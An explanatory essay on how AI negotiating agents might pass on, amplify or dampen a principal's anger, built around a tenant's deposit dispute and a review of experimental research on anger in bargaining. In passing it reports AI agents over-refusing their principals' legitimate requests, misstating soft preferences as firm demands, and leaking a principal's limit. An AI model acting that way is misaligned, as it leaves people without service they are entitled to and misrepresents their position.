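# Should negotiating AI agents amplify or dampen their principals' anger?

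## What does it mean for an agent to pass on, amplify or dampen anger?

An AI negotiating agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that makes and answers offers for a person or an organisation. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) names services that make phone calls for consumers, including Li's employer, Pine AI, which negotiates bills and pursues customer-service complaints. When the people they represent are angry, agents can pass on that anger unchanged, amplify it, dampen it or leave it out. This choice can affect both what those people get and how the dispute goes.

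MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes four positions that Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University distinguish for AI in a negotiation: in front of a party as its agent, beside it, behind it, or between the two sides. An AI coach or mediator also deals with anger, but only the agent in front speaks to the other side on the angry person's behalf.

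### The deposit case

A landlord withholds a tenant's 1,200 deposit. The tenant tells an AI agent, "Tell him he's a thief, I want all of it by Friday or I'll ruin him online."

That sentence contains a demand for the full 1,200, a Friday deadline, an accusation and a threat, all in an angry tone. The accusation is "thief", which is stronger than "you owe me money" because it implies that the landlord knows he has no right to the deposit. A landlord who sincerely believes the tenant wrecked the carpet may be wrong without being a thief. The threat is "I'll ruin him online", which is what she says she will do if he doesn't pay. An agent could write, "Please return the full 1,200 by Friday; otherwise my client will publish an account of what happened." That message is almost courteous, and it keeps the demand, the deadline and a version of the threat but drops the accusation. Because "thief"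 is both a claim and an insult, an agent that removes the insult has to decide what to do about the claim.

The tenant is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for and takes instructions from. The landlord is the *counterpart*, and so is any agent he sends in his place.

Her instruction doesn't state her *limit*, the worst terms she would still accept. The limit depends on her *fallback*, what she gets without an agreement. Suppose her fallback is a claim in a small-claims court. She puts her chance of winning the full 1,200 at 80 percent, and the cost in fees and lost time at 60. The claim is then worth 0.8 × 1,200 − 60 = 900 to her, so she should take any settlement above 900. If the landlord also gives her an 80 percent chance, and his own costs would be 90, he expects to lose 0.8 × 1,200 + 90 = 1,050 in court and should accept any settlement below that. Any figure between 900 and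 1,050 leaves both better off than a hearing, and the gap of 150 equals the combined court costs they would save.

Now suppose the landlord thinks she has only an even chance. His limit drops to 690, and no figure suits both sides. The negotiation then ends without agreement, in an *impasse*, even if nobody has spoken angrily.

The tenant and landlord can negotiate over timing as well as money. If the landlord is short of cash this week, a two-week delay might be worth 100 to him and cost the tenant only 20. Both then do better if he pays 1,050 in two weeks instead of 1,000 on Friday. Each side gives way on what it cares about less, and negotiation researchers call the resulting value *joint gains*. But the agent can find this trade only if it knows whether Friday matters to the tenant or she just happened to say it.

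An agent's *mandate* is what the principal has authorised it to say, offer and accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents in negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits and other matters, specifies the mandate with two thresholds. The agent may accept an offer above the higher threshold without asking, must never accept one below the lower threshold, and has to check with the principal about anything in between. The tenant might set these at 1,150 and 900. Every cash settlement the landlord would agree to on Friday would then fall between the two and need her approval.

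### Deal-making and disputes

Renting a new flat is *deal-making*, because the parties are bargaining over a new exchange. If the rent is too high, the tenant can try another landlord. The disagreement over the deposit is a *dispute*, because one side makes a claim about a past wrong and the other rejects it. The tenant can't go to another landlord to recover her 1,200.

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) argues that because of this difference, people tend to respond to anger with compromise in deal-making and retaliation in disputes. Of 2,025 disputes over a basketball jersey, role-played by online participants, 19 percent ended in impasse, compared with 3 percent in an earlier collection of negotiations over camping supplies. Some of that gap probably comes from the script, which gave buyer and seller conflicting accounts of the sale and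 was designed to evoke strong emotions. Still, the deposit case also involves money already paid, two versions of the facts, and a reputation at risk.

One of the quarrels they print is ten messages long. The buyer opens by asking for a refund. The seller offers 50 dollars and wants an apology, and later accuses the buyer of lying. The buyer threatens to post a screenshot, the seller threatens to report fraud, the buyer threatens to go to the Attorney General, and the seller walks away. Nobody mentions the refund after the third message. This is an *escalation spiral*, a run of exchanges in which each side answers anger with more anger.

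### Anger felt, expressed and ordered

The anger the tenant may feel when she opens the app is different from *expressed anger*, which is anger shown in words, face or voice, whether or not anyone feels it. Both differ from *ordered anger*, which is an instruction to someone else to express anger. A property manager who feels no anger can order a furious letter because such letters have worked before, and a furious tenant can ask for a polite one because she still needs a reference.

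An AI agent typically expresses anger because it has been told to. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) prompted language models with an emotion label such as anger, a line of instructions on how to behave, and a direction to keep showing the emotion throughout. They do not assume that the models feel anything, and the deposit case doesn't depend on whether they do, because the landlord sees only a message. He cannot tell from it whether the tenant is furious, whether she calmly asked the agent to sound furious, or whether the model added the anger itself.

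The tenant's sentence "Tell him he's a thief" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it is an order to send those words, but people also say such things to a friend who understands not to pass them on.

### What the agent can do with it

The messages below are all possible responses to the same instruction.

| What the agent does | What the landlord might read |
|---|---|
| Relay | "You're a thief. She wants all of it by Friday or she'll ruin you online." |
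| Amplify | "You are a thief and a disgrace. Pay all 1,200 by Friday or she will make sure nobody ever rents from you again." |
| Dampen, keeping the demand | "My client asks for the full 1,200 by Friday. Otherwise she will write publicly about how you handled the deposit." |
| Dampen, changing the demand | "My client would like most of her deposit back soon and hopes the two of you can sort this out." |
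| Put the anger into plain words | "My client is angry because you have kept 1,200 and sent no list of damage. She wants all of it by Friday." |
| Refuse | Nothing yet. The agent tells the tenant which part it will not send, and why. |

An agent *relays* anger when it passes it on at about the strength the principal gave it. This is harder than copying her words, because the same words may well affect the landlord more strongly than she meant. She spoke in private, in a burst, to something that would not be hurt, but he gets a written message that he can reread, forward to a lawyer or show to a judge.

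To *amplify* is to express more anger than the principal did. An agent that does this tends to add new content too. The tenant never mentioned the landlord's future tenants or a campaign against him, but the amplified message commits her to one. An agent can also make a demand firmer without expressing anger. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference hardening" for an agent presenting its user's soft preference as a fixed requirement. If the tenant only hoped for Friday, "Friday is final" misstates her position, however politely the agent puts it.

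To *dampen* anger is to express less of it than the principal did. Of the two dampened messages in the table, the first keeps everything the tenant asked for and drops only the insult. The second gives up part of the money and the deadline, and it hints that she is keen to settle. Li and Shi count such hints as a failure of loyalty even when the agent reveals no number, as when an agent selling a used car says the seller "seems pretty motivated". Revealing the principal's limit is worse. When Liu added one sentence stating it to an otherwise careful rule-based agent, the agent's average share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu had programmed the counterpart to exploit exactly that disclosure, and real landlords will exploit it less efficiently, but an agent trying to sound conciliatory could easily say "she'd settle for 900".

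An agent that puts the anger into plain words reports it without acting it out. The landlord learns that she is angry and what about, and he can respond by sending the list.

An agent can refuse the whole instruction or one part of it, most likely the threat. Refusal differs from dampening because the tenant knows about it and can send the words herself or find another agent. An agent that refuses too readily also fails her. Three of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested refused so many of their own principal's legitimate requests that over-refusal made up most of the harm those models did.

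### Tone, demand and decision

The agent controls how a message sounds, what it asks for, and whether to accept an offer or walk away. Any one of these can change without the others. If the previous demand was 1,200, "Give me 900 and get out of my life, you crook" is furious but lowers the demand by a quarter. "Thank you for your offer of 800. My client will file her claim on Monday" is polite but ends the talks.

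Software can also separate an agent's wording from its decisions. In Liu's benchmark, the agent writes a message each turn and separately picks an action from a fixed list that includes proposing, accepting, rejecting and asking the principal. Four of the counterpart's seven tactics likewise change only its language, not its schedule of concessions. Pan and colleagues separate the decision further by requiring the user's consent, where a user is present, before an agent's acceptance closes a deal. The tenant could therefore leave the wording to the agent and still make the final decision about the money. Style and haggling were also separate in a live market, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where an agent told to talk like an exasperated cowboy still bargained a 75-dollar bicycle down to 65.

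An agent's tone and its bargaining decisions don't stay separate by themselves. When Luca and colleagues told buyer agents to be angry, the agents closed 0.39 percent of their negotiations, against 15.33 percent for buyers with no assigned emotion. (Both figures are low partly because half of the set-ups gave the buyer too little money for any valid deal.) The anger prompt also included the instruction to "respond firmly", which is advice about bargaining as much as tone, but results were consistent when the researchers supplied the emotion label alone. The five models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a tenant who asks for an angry letter could get an agent that rejects an offer of 1,000 because that is what an angry person would do.

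### Loyalty and lower conflict

The tenant is entitled to an agent on her side. For Li and Shi, such an agent protects her private information, holds her stated positions under pressure and rejects what she did not authorise, without refusing her reasonable requests. The duties of human agents, such as lawyers, set a more detailed standard. There is also a case for reducing hostility and broken-off talks, which benefits the landlord and often people outside the dispute. Developers are still working out how to combine loyalty to the user with these wider benefits. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and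 the rules it must follow.

An agent can often dampen its principal's anger without sacrificing the principal's interests. The landlord already has the tenant's money, so if he takes offence and stops replying, she has to go to court to get it back. In a competition described by MIT Sloan, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, an agent told to use "ruthless tactics" did poorly because others kept walking away. An agent told to build rapport, and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, did well for itself and left its counterparts feeling better about the talks. This result applies only loosely to the deposit dispute, because ruthlessness is not the same as anger and the agents were negotiating sales and contracts rather than disputes over a past wrong. It still counts against the idea that a loyal agent has to be harsh.

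Loyalty to the tenant conflicts with keeping the peace when the landlord needs to know that she is angry. If he assumes that she will give up rather than file a claim, he expects to lose almost nothing, and a gentle note will reinforce that assumption. She has to show that she is serious. She can do that by expressing anger, but a completed court form would probably work better.

They can also differ over what she wants. The quarrels Rakshit and colleagues collected were about apologies and bad reviews as well as refunds, and the tenant may care more about telling this man what he did than about the last 100. If, to get a slightly higher offer, the agent drops her accusation without telling her, it is pursuing a goal she never gave it.

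Sometimes a loyal agent should reach no agreement. In a tenth of Liu's scenarios, no settlement fits the principal's final mandate, so the agent succeeds only by walking away. If the landlord will not pay more than 690 and the tenant's claim is worth 900 to her, an agent that settles to keep the peace costs her at least 210.

If the landlord fears bad reviews more than he wants to keep the 1,200, passing on "I'll ruin him online" at full strength may frighten him into paying the whole sum by Friday.

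## When does showing anger win concessions?

Anger may win concessions from the landlord even without a threat. In many experiments since the early 2000s, people bargaining over a new deal have conceded more to an angry counterpart than to a calm or cheerful one. The effect has many exceptions, though, and it did not appear when two researchers had pairs of real people bargain for cash.

### Selling phones to an angry buyer

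Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, had 128 students at the University of Amsterdam sell a consignment of mobile phones by computer. (The experiments also appeared in a journal article with De Dreu and Manstead, *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004).) The students thought the buyer was another student, but it was a program that made everyone the same six offers. They negotiated price, warranty and service contract, using a chart that showed how many points each term was worth to them, up to 760 for the best deal. Points turned into tickets for a lottery with a prize of about 40 dollars. Sellers who reached no agreement got no tickets, so holding out for better terms was risky.

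After three of the six rounds, the seller read a short note giving the buyer's next offer. For one group, the note also contained a line such as "This offer makes me really angry". Another group read lines such as "I am happy with this offer", and the rest saw only the offer. By the last round, sellers with an angry buyer had lowered their demands by an average of 210 points, compared with 173 for those with an unemotional buyer and 122 for those with a happy buyer.

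Ten points on the sellers' chart equalled one dollar on the price of a phone, so compared with an unemotional note, anger lowered sellers' demands by the equivalent of $3.70 a phone and happiness raised them by $5.10. Several later experiments compare anger only with happiness, which can make anger look more effective than it would against a neutral message. A tenant who decides against an angry letter will probably send a businesslike one rather than a cheerful one.

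These figures describe demands, because van Kleef stopped every negotiation after the sixth round, beyond which people tend to suspect that they are playing against a computer. Nobody knows how many of the sellers would have closed a deal.

The sellers also had reason to think the anger was sincere, because their instructions said the buyer did not know they could read the notes. The landlord, however, knows that somebody wanted him to read the agent's message. Van Kleef also tested open anger, with 77 students who saw both the buyer's private notes and messages the buyer had knowingly sent. The sellers' demands averaged 532 points when notes and messages were both angry, and about the same, 541, when both were happy. The buyer did best when the notes were angry and the messages were happy, with demands averaging 465.

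Van Kleef's explanation is that open anger frightened the sellers and so distracted them from the private notes. Sellers who received angry messages did report more fear. The result is weak evidence by itself, because each group had only about 17 people and the mixture of signals was odd. But it is a reason not to assume that overheard anger and anger sent directly will work equally well.

Open anger has won concessions in other experiments. *Anger in social conflict*, a review by Van Kleef, van Dijk and colleagues (2007), describes experiments from *Get mad and get more than even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006). The experiments used a written scenario and then a face-to-face negotiation in which one person was told to show either anger or no emotion. People conceded more to the angry negotiators than to the unemotional ones because the angry ones seemed tougher.

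### What the counterpart infers

The usual explanation is that negotiators don't know each other's limits and look for clues in each other's offers and moods. If a buyer gets angry at the seller's price, the seller may conclude that the buyer can't go much higher. Holding out now seems likely to end without a deal, so the seller lowers the price. A happy buyer seems able to pay more, so the seller can safely hold out.

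To test this, van Kleef ran the phone sale again with 103 students as sellers and varied how fast the buyer conceded. The students also guessed the worst terms the buyer would accept, on a scale from 1 to 15 where a higher number meant a tougher limit. When the buyer conceded slowly, sellers put an angry buyer's limit at 8.98 and a happy buyer's at 7.17. They lowered their demands by 240 points for the angry buyer and by 73 for the happy one.

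When the buyer conceded quickly, the sellers' guesses were almost the same for both moods, and the gap in concessions (208 against 166) was not statistically significant. The sellers could see an agreement coming, so they didn't need to study the buyer's mood. If the tenant's agent sends a furious message along with a large drop in her demand, the fury will probably do little to win further concessions.

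Guesses about the buyer's limits explained only part of anger's effect. When van Kleef controlled for them, the standardised effect of the buyer's emotion on concessions fell from 0.57 to 0.34. The rest may come from something besides calculation, such as a wish to make the unpleasantness stop.

In the deposit case, anger helps the tenant only if it leads the landlord to guess a limit he is still willing to meet. Suppose he has offered 800 and guesses that she would settle for 820. The least she would actually accept is 900, and he would pay up to 1,050 to stay out of court. If an angry reply raises his guess to 950, he may offer 950, which is 50 more than her limit. But if the reply is so fierce that he raises his guess to 1,100, he will think no deal is possible and may stop making offers.

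It is also unclear whether the anger itself wins concessions. Van Dijk, van Kleef and colleagues (2008) point out in *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* that a buyer who is angry about an offer is also saying that the offer is unacceptable. The unemotional buyers in the phone sale never said that, so the experiment could not separate the effect of anger from the effect of calling the offer unacceptable.

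Van Dijk and colleagues separated anger from reactions to an offer by having the other player respond angrily or happily to general remarks about bargaining before anyone had made an offer. Participants still offered more to the angry player than to the happy one, and their guesses about that player's limit accounted for the whole difference. So anger can suggest a high limit even when it is not a comment on an offer. But if the landlord mainly needs to learn that 800 is too low, an agent can tell him so calmly. None of these experiments compared anger with a firm, polite refusal, which is the comparison that matters most to the tenant.

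### Inference and emotional reaction

A counterpart may also get angry in return. In the first phone sale, sellers with an angry buyer reported more anger than the other sellers and liked their buyer much less, but they still conceded.

Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead built a general theory, *emotions as social information*, around these two responses in 2010. It holds that one person's emotion affects another's behaviour through inference and emotional reaction. In inference, the observer works out what the emotion reveals about the other person's intentions. In emotional reaction, the observer feels something in return. According to *The Surprising Power of Sadness*, a working paper that applies the theory, anger usually leads people to infer dominance and also puts them on the defensive. The angry party gets a concession if the inference has the stronger effect, and resistance if the emotional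 reaction does.

### Power and alternatives

Whether showing anger wins concessions depends heavily on how much the counterpart needs an agreement. In experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens, only people with poor alternatives conceded more to an angry negotiator. Van Kleef and colleagues describe five further studies, run in the Netherlands and Italy with students, managers and members of the public, that found the same pattern for power more generally. The other side's anger did not sway negotiators who had an attractive fallback, strong support from their management or a senior position.

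Powerful people can also resist an opponent's anger. In *Expressing anger in conflict* (2007), van Kleef and Côté propose that people in a weak position cannot risk acting on their irritation, so they attend to what the anger reveals about the other side. People in a strong position can take that risk. In their experiments, weak negotiators conceded to an angry opponent whether or not the anger seemed justified. Strong negotiators conceded less than weak ones, and least when they thought the anger was unjustified.

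Van Dijk and colleagues show most clearly that a counterpart can read the anger correctly and still not give way. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject. A rejection normally leaves both players with nothing, but in one version it took only 10 percent off the offer. The people making offers in that version still believed that angry players had higher limits than happy ones, but they no longer had any reason to act on that belief, and they offered the angry players less.

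The tenant has a similar problem with a landlord who doubts that she will file a claim. He may well believe that she is furious and won't accept less than 1,000. But her anger won't get her the money unless he also thinks that refusing will leave him worse off.

A counterpart who knows more than the angry party can also respond by lying. In another of van Dijk's experiments, participants offered to split 100 chips with another player, who did not know that the chips were worth twice as much to the participant. Before making an offer, participants could tell the truth about the chips or claim that they were worth the same to both. They lied more often to angry players than to happy ones, and then tended to offer half the chips, which looked fair but gave the participant twice as much value. Similarly, the landlord knows the state of the carpet and what it would cost to repair. If the tenant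 can't check, her anger may be more likely to get her an inflated repair bill than a better offer. An agent could ask for photographs and an invoice before showing anger.

Anger is riskier still when the counterpart can choose whom to deal with. Van Kleef and colleagues report two experiments in which three players bargained over who would join together and share a prize. A player who got angry about a proposal was more likely to be left out of the final agreement, since the other two could reach one without that player. A renter competing with other applicants for a flat is in roughly that position, but a tenant reclaiming her deposit isn't, because the landlord can't settle her claim with anyone else.

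Deadlines also matter. In an experiment described in the same review, the other side's anger did not affect people negotiating under strong time pressure, apparently because they had no attention to spare for working out what it meant. Demanding "all of it by Friday" may therefore weaken the effect of the accompanying anger, although a Friday deadline probably leaves the landlord enough time to think.

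### Culture, strength and target

How people respond to anger also depends on whether they find it appropriate, which *The Surprising Power of Sadness* links to culture. In one set of experiments, Asian and Asian American negotiators made smaller concessions to an angry opponent than European American negotiators did. But when the researchers presented anger as appropriate in a negotiation, Asian and Asian American participants conceded as much as European Americans typically did, and when they presented it as inappropriate, European Americans conceded as little as Asian and Asian American participants typically did. The difference therefore seems to come from norms about bargaining, which can also differ between industries or families. An agent that predicts the landlord's response from his nationality could easily be wrong.

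The strength of the anger also matters, and it bears most directly on whether an agent should amplify or dampen it. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* reports two experiments by Adam and Brett. In one, 226 American undergraduates negotiated face to face about a student project, and in the other, 170 people recruited online negotiated the sale of mobile phones by computer. In both, concessions rose as anger increased from none to moderate, then fell as it grew stronger.

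If that curve holds generally, no single rule about amplifying or dampening can be right. Amplifying may move a mildly annoyed message towards the peak, but it moves a furious one further past it. Relaying the anger unchanged leaves it at whatever level the principal's temper set. The tenant's "he's a thief" and "I'll ruin him online" are probably past the peak already, so dampening them could make her anger more effective. However, nobody can tell an agent where the peak lies for this landlord. The experiments establish the curve's shape for students and online participants, but they don't provide a scale that could be applied to a letter about a carpet.

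The target of the anger may matter more than its strength. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) varied one word in the buyer's messages, so that some participants read "this offer makes me really angry" and others read "this person makes me really angry". People conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one when the anger was about the offer, and less when it was about them. People can respond to anger about their offer by making a better one, but they have no such remedy for anger about themselves and tend to become hostile.

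The word "thief" expresses anger at the landlord himself. If the agent instead says plainly that its principal is angry about the missing list of damage and the offer of 800, the landlord has two things he can fix.

### Real people and real money

A meta-analysis of 64 published and unpublished studies, covering three decades, supports the general finding that negotiators who express negative emotions usually win larger concessions but are trusted less. The other side conceded partly because of what they inferred about the negotiator's limits and toughness, and partly because of their own emotional reactions, much as the theory predicts. The analysis covered negative emotions in general, not just anger, and results varied with power, culture and experimental design.

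That last source of variation is serious. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, examined the methods of 142 studies that Adam and Brett reviewed in 2015. In 85 percent of them, the angry party was a computer program or an actor working for the researchers. Only 6 percent tied participants' pay directly to the bargaining outcome. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people conceding points of little value to a counterpart that could not be provoked.

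Jang and Bottom then had real participants negotiate in pairs. A buyer and a seller had ten minutes to agree on five terms for a software package, and each could earn up to $11.50. The researchers asked some buyers to send angry messages and others to stay neutral, and paid a bonus of up to $2.50 for getting the assigned emotion across. On average the anger got across, though many buyers held back and nearly a third of those asked to be angry earned no bonus. Showing anger won the buyers nothing, as the two groups' results differed by only about 37 points, or four cents, which is no more than chance would produce. The only two pairs that failed to agree both had a buyer assigned to be angry.

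With 66 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and half-hearted anger may work less well than real anger. But sellers who saw more anger in their buyer did not concede more.

Jang and Bottom offer an explanation that calls for caution about the earlier results. When points are nearly worthless, people may concede just to make an unpleasant person stop. The researchers asked 125 business students to choose between pairs of imaginary negotiations, which differed in points, messages and whether the points would become money. On average, the students would have given up about 11,500 of the 15,000 points at stake to avoid receiving an angry message. They also valued points more when the points converted to cash. A landlord would lose real money by conceding, and he could avoid an angry message for free by not opening it.

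A wish for quiet can't fully explain the concessions, because van Kleef's sellers also changed their guesses about the buyer's limit. Still, the tenant's case resembles Jang and Bottom's design more than the phone sale, because both sides are people, the money is real, and the landlord can answer back.

### When the angry party is a computer

In most of these experiments a program produced the anger, but participants thought it came from a person. The landlord, however, may know that software is writing to him. If anger works because it reveals a limit, he could reasonably question whether a program's anger reveals the limit of the person it represents.

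*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) repeated the phone sale with 150 participants from a business school, who were told they were bargaining with a computer. It kept the payoffs and the program's sequence of offers. The agent expressed emotion either in typed sentences, such as "I am starting to get really angry", or on an animated face. Like van Kleef's study, it left out anyone who reached an agreement before the sixth round. Because the payoffs were the same, the results of the two experiments fit in one table.

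| Whom the sellers thought they faced | Angry | No emotion | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student, in van Kleef's experiment | 210 | 173 | 122 |
| A computer using text, in de Melo and colleagues' experiment | 180 | 111 | 44 |
| A computer with an animated face, in the same experiment | 128 | 91 | 55 |

*Average number of points by which sellers lowered their demands between the first and last rounds.*

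The order is the same in every row. People conceded more to an angry computer than to a happy one, and the difference was statistically significant. With text and faces combined, they also conceded about 51 points more to an angry computer than to an unemotional one, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but with some 40 people in each group, a gap that size could plausibly have arisen by chance. Anger seems to win concessions even when people know they face a machine, but the evidence that it wins more than neutrality does is only suggestive. De Melo and colleagues also warned against designing agents that are always angry, since people often have to deal with each other again.

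The same year, a team that included two of the same researchers found no such effect. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, Antos, De Melo and colleagues had 88 people play 1,056 games in which they divided gold, silver, bronze and iron coins with computer agents. Each agent followed one of four strategies. For example, a selfish agent offered a single coin every time, while a tit-for-tat agent became more generous when the person did. Some agents had no face or a blank one, some always smiled, some always looked angry, and some changed expression in response to the person's offers.

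The agents' strategy strongly affected how fast people conceded, but their anger had no effect. Participants walked away only from selfish agents, and up to a quarter did so. People had clearly noticed the faces, though, because when they later had to pick one of the agents as a partner in a trust game, they preferred angry faces to smiling ones among the selfish agents and the reverse among the tit-for-tat agents. They seem to have liked agents whose expressions matched their behavior.

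Antos and colleagues suggest that the anger failed because it told people nothing new. Once an agent has offered one coin three times in a row, a frown adds no information about whether it will offer two. They proposed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and it needs some adjusting, because the agents in the phone sale also followed a script and showed the same emotion whatever the seller did. The more important difference may be how well participants could learn the script. They had one negotiation of six rounds in the phone sale, but twelve negotiations of up to fifteen rounds in the coin games, where they could see how each strategy worked.

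Both experiments date from when agents expressed anger with a stock sentence or an animated frown. A language model can object to a particular offer and give its reasons, so the other side could learn more from its anger. But people now know that it will sound furious whenever someone asks it to.

The 2011 agents also weren't bargaining on anyone's behalf. The tenant's agent represents a person with a real fallback and a real limit, which the landlord wants to know. If he believes that the tenant is angry and that the agent is passing her anger on, he can draw the same conclusions as van Kleef's sellers did. But he can't learn anything about her from the agent's anger if he thinks the app writes to every landlord in this tone.

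## When does anger backfire?

A tenant's anger can backfire even when it convinces the landlord that the tenant is serious, because the landlord may still reply with an insult instead of a better offer. People seem to respond to anger this way more often in disputes than in deal-making, and some of the best evidence comes from real disputes between eBay users.

### Angry claims on eBay

In the early 2000s, eBay users who couldn't resolve a complaint could take it to SquareTrade, an online dispute service. SquareTrade forwarded the complaint to the other party, and if the two still couldn't agree, the person who had filed it could pay $15 for a mediator. Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004) studied 355 of these mediated cases in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*. The average dispute was over about $500, and 42 percent of the cases settled.

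The researchers looked only at what each side wrote before the mediator got involved. A word-counting program measured the share of words that expressed anger, such as "hate" or "pissed". The more anger the filer showed, the more the other party showed in reply, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.49. Angry filers also settled less often, though the correlation was only −0.11. The filer's anger seemed to make settlement less likely by provoking an angry reply, because adding a direct link from the filer's anger to settlement did not improve the statistical model.

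Filers who opened by showing they were willing to resolve the dispute, for example by proposing terms, more often got a constructive reply and more often settled. Only 4 percent of filers opened this way.

These are correlations, so anger may not have caused all of the failures. People probably get angriest at those who have treated them worst, and such people may be hard to settle with anyway. The link between the two sides' anger remained after the researchers controlled for the money at stake, the respondent's reputation and whether a rating was in dispute, but they had no measure of who was in the right. They also left out 93 cases in which the other party never answered, so the real damage was greater than they found if angry complaints drove some of those people to silence.

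Anger did no detectable harm when the other party already had a bad reputation. eBay users rated each other publicly after a sale. Friedman and colleagues' coefficients imply that when the other party had no poor ratings, each extra percentage point of angry words went with about 60 percent lower odds of settlement. The estimated harm disappears at around eight poor ratings for every hundred good ones. Above that level, anger seems to help slightly, but the benefit was not statistically significant.

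The researchers' explanation is that people with poor ratings had more to lose from another one, which fits the earlier finding that anger works best on people who need an agreement. They acknowledge that these people may also have known they were partly to blame. Either way, the tenant's agent could benefit from reading the landlord's reviews before choosing a tone. An angry letter may be less risky if the landlord already has a string of complaints about deposits than if he has a clean record and is proud of it.

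In 2004, Friedman and colleagues suggested that dispute websites might do better not to forward the opening statements, or to let a mediator filter them first. Either change would, in effect, dampen the anger before it reached the other side.

### The quarrel over the jersey

The eBay records don't show what each side privately wanted or how each felt afterwards. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collected both by staging the jersey dispute with 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries, although pairs of Americans were by far the largest group.

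In the story, the buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received a different jersey. According to the seller's instructions, the listing never promised a Bryant jersey and all sales are final. Each has already posted a bad review of the other. They argue by text chat over the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise, and either can walk away after eight messages.

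Before the chat, each participant divided 100 points among these issues by how much each mattered to them. The points determined a bonus of up to $3, while an impasse paid a flat 70 cents. Many pairs could therefore find joint gains, for example when the buyer cared mainly about the refund and the seller about the buyer's review.

Rakshit and colleagues found that a third of the disputes with the most frustration ended in impasse, compared with 19 percent of all disputes and 6 percent of those with the least frustration. Participants reported the frustration afterwards, so a failed negotiation may have affected how much they remembered. To see how the disputes developed, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, score the emotions in each message.

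Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the pair eventually agreed. When sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger tended to fade and the pair usually settled, but when sellers answered with anger, both sides got angrier and the talks were more likely to collapse. Sellers in disputes that ended in agreement also expressed more compassion at the start, and their buyers responded with compassion too.

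A dispute that opens angrily can therefore still be resolved, but that depends heavily on the other side's self-control. The researchers suggest that the jersey sellers may have kept their tempers because people expect sellers to be polite to customers. A private landlord may feel no such obligation. If he answers the tenant's first message with an insult, her agent can still decide whether to insult him back.

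The same scores predicted how people felt about the dispute afterwards. Participants rated their feelings about the terms, the fairness of the process, their relationship with the other person, and themselves, including whether they had lost face. For buyers, the emotions in the chat explained over 40 percent of the variance in feelings about the process and the relationship. Earlier research on deal-making found that anger explained only about 5 percent of the variance in satisfaction with the agreement. None of these figures measures money or whether people settled.

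The comparison also exaggerates the difference between disputes and deals. GPT-4o's scores explained 27 percent of the variance on average across all four kinds of feeling and both roles. The older emotion-recognition model from the deal-making research explained 11 percent when Rakshit and colleagues applied it to the jersey disputes. Much of the apparent difference therefore comes from better software. Hale and colleagues also fitted a model to half of the American disputes. It explained 24 percent of the variance in disputes between other Americans but only 5 percent in disputes between South Africans. Either the South Africans' emotions had different effects or GPT-4o misread them, and an agent judging a stranger's mood from text could misread it too.

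Research that Hale and colleagues cite found that people's feelings about a negotiation are a better predictor than the economic result of whether they will keep to the agreement and deal with the same person again. The tenant needs the landlord to pay what he promises, and an angry letter may affect whether he does.

### After the handshake

Anger can win a concession in a negotiation and still leave the angry party worse off. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) note that it can also make people want to retaliate, and someone can concede openly while retaliating secretly.

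In two experiments reported in *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef (2012) found that negotiators secretly retaliated against angry opponents. In the first, negotiators with equal power conceded to an angry opponent but also sabotaged them, apparently because they felt mistreated. In the second, people with little power conceded more to a powerful opponent who got angry, then retaliated covertly. Powerful people made tough demands whether or not their weaker opponent was angry, but they also retaliated covertly against anger. A weak negotiator who gets angry at a powerful one may therefore provoke retaliation without winning a concession.

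Most landlords can retaliate quietly. One who agrees to return 950 can pay late, invent a bank problem or write a lukewarm reference. The tenant might never connect any of this with her letter.

Anger may do more harm if it is *feigned*, or shown but not felt. Campagna and colleagues (2016) tested feigned anger in four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*. It brought little immediate benefit and made people less likely to carry out the deal well. The researchers call this "blowback". The pretence set off a cycle of reactions that left both sides with real anger and less trust in each other.

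Jang and Bottom measured the later damage. After the software negotiation in which anger gained the buyers nothing, the seller chose how much effort to put into the project. The seller could spend between 5,000 and 8,500 points, which gave the project a 50 to 80 percent chance of succeeding. The buyer never found out how much the seller had spent.

Sellers who saw more anger in their buyer thought the buyer cared less about them, and then spent less on the project. The effect was small, roughly half a percentage point off the chance of success for each step on a nine-point anger scale. It was not statistically significant when the researchers compared buyers told to act angry with buyers told to stay neutral. The finding depends on how much anger the sellers perceived, and a seller who already disliked the buyer might have perceived more.

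Feigning anger also affects the person who does it. *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* (Campagna, Mislin and Bottom, 2019) found in five studies that negotiators who used anger as a tactic felt guilty about how they had treated the other side and believed that the other side trusted them less. When carrying out the deal, they tried to make up for it by cooperating more, even at their own expense. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* (2023) likewise found in three studies that faking anger made people feel guilty, think less of themselves and value the negotiation less.

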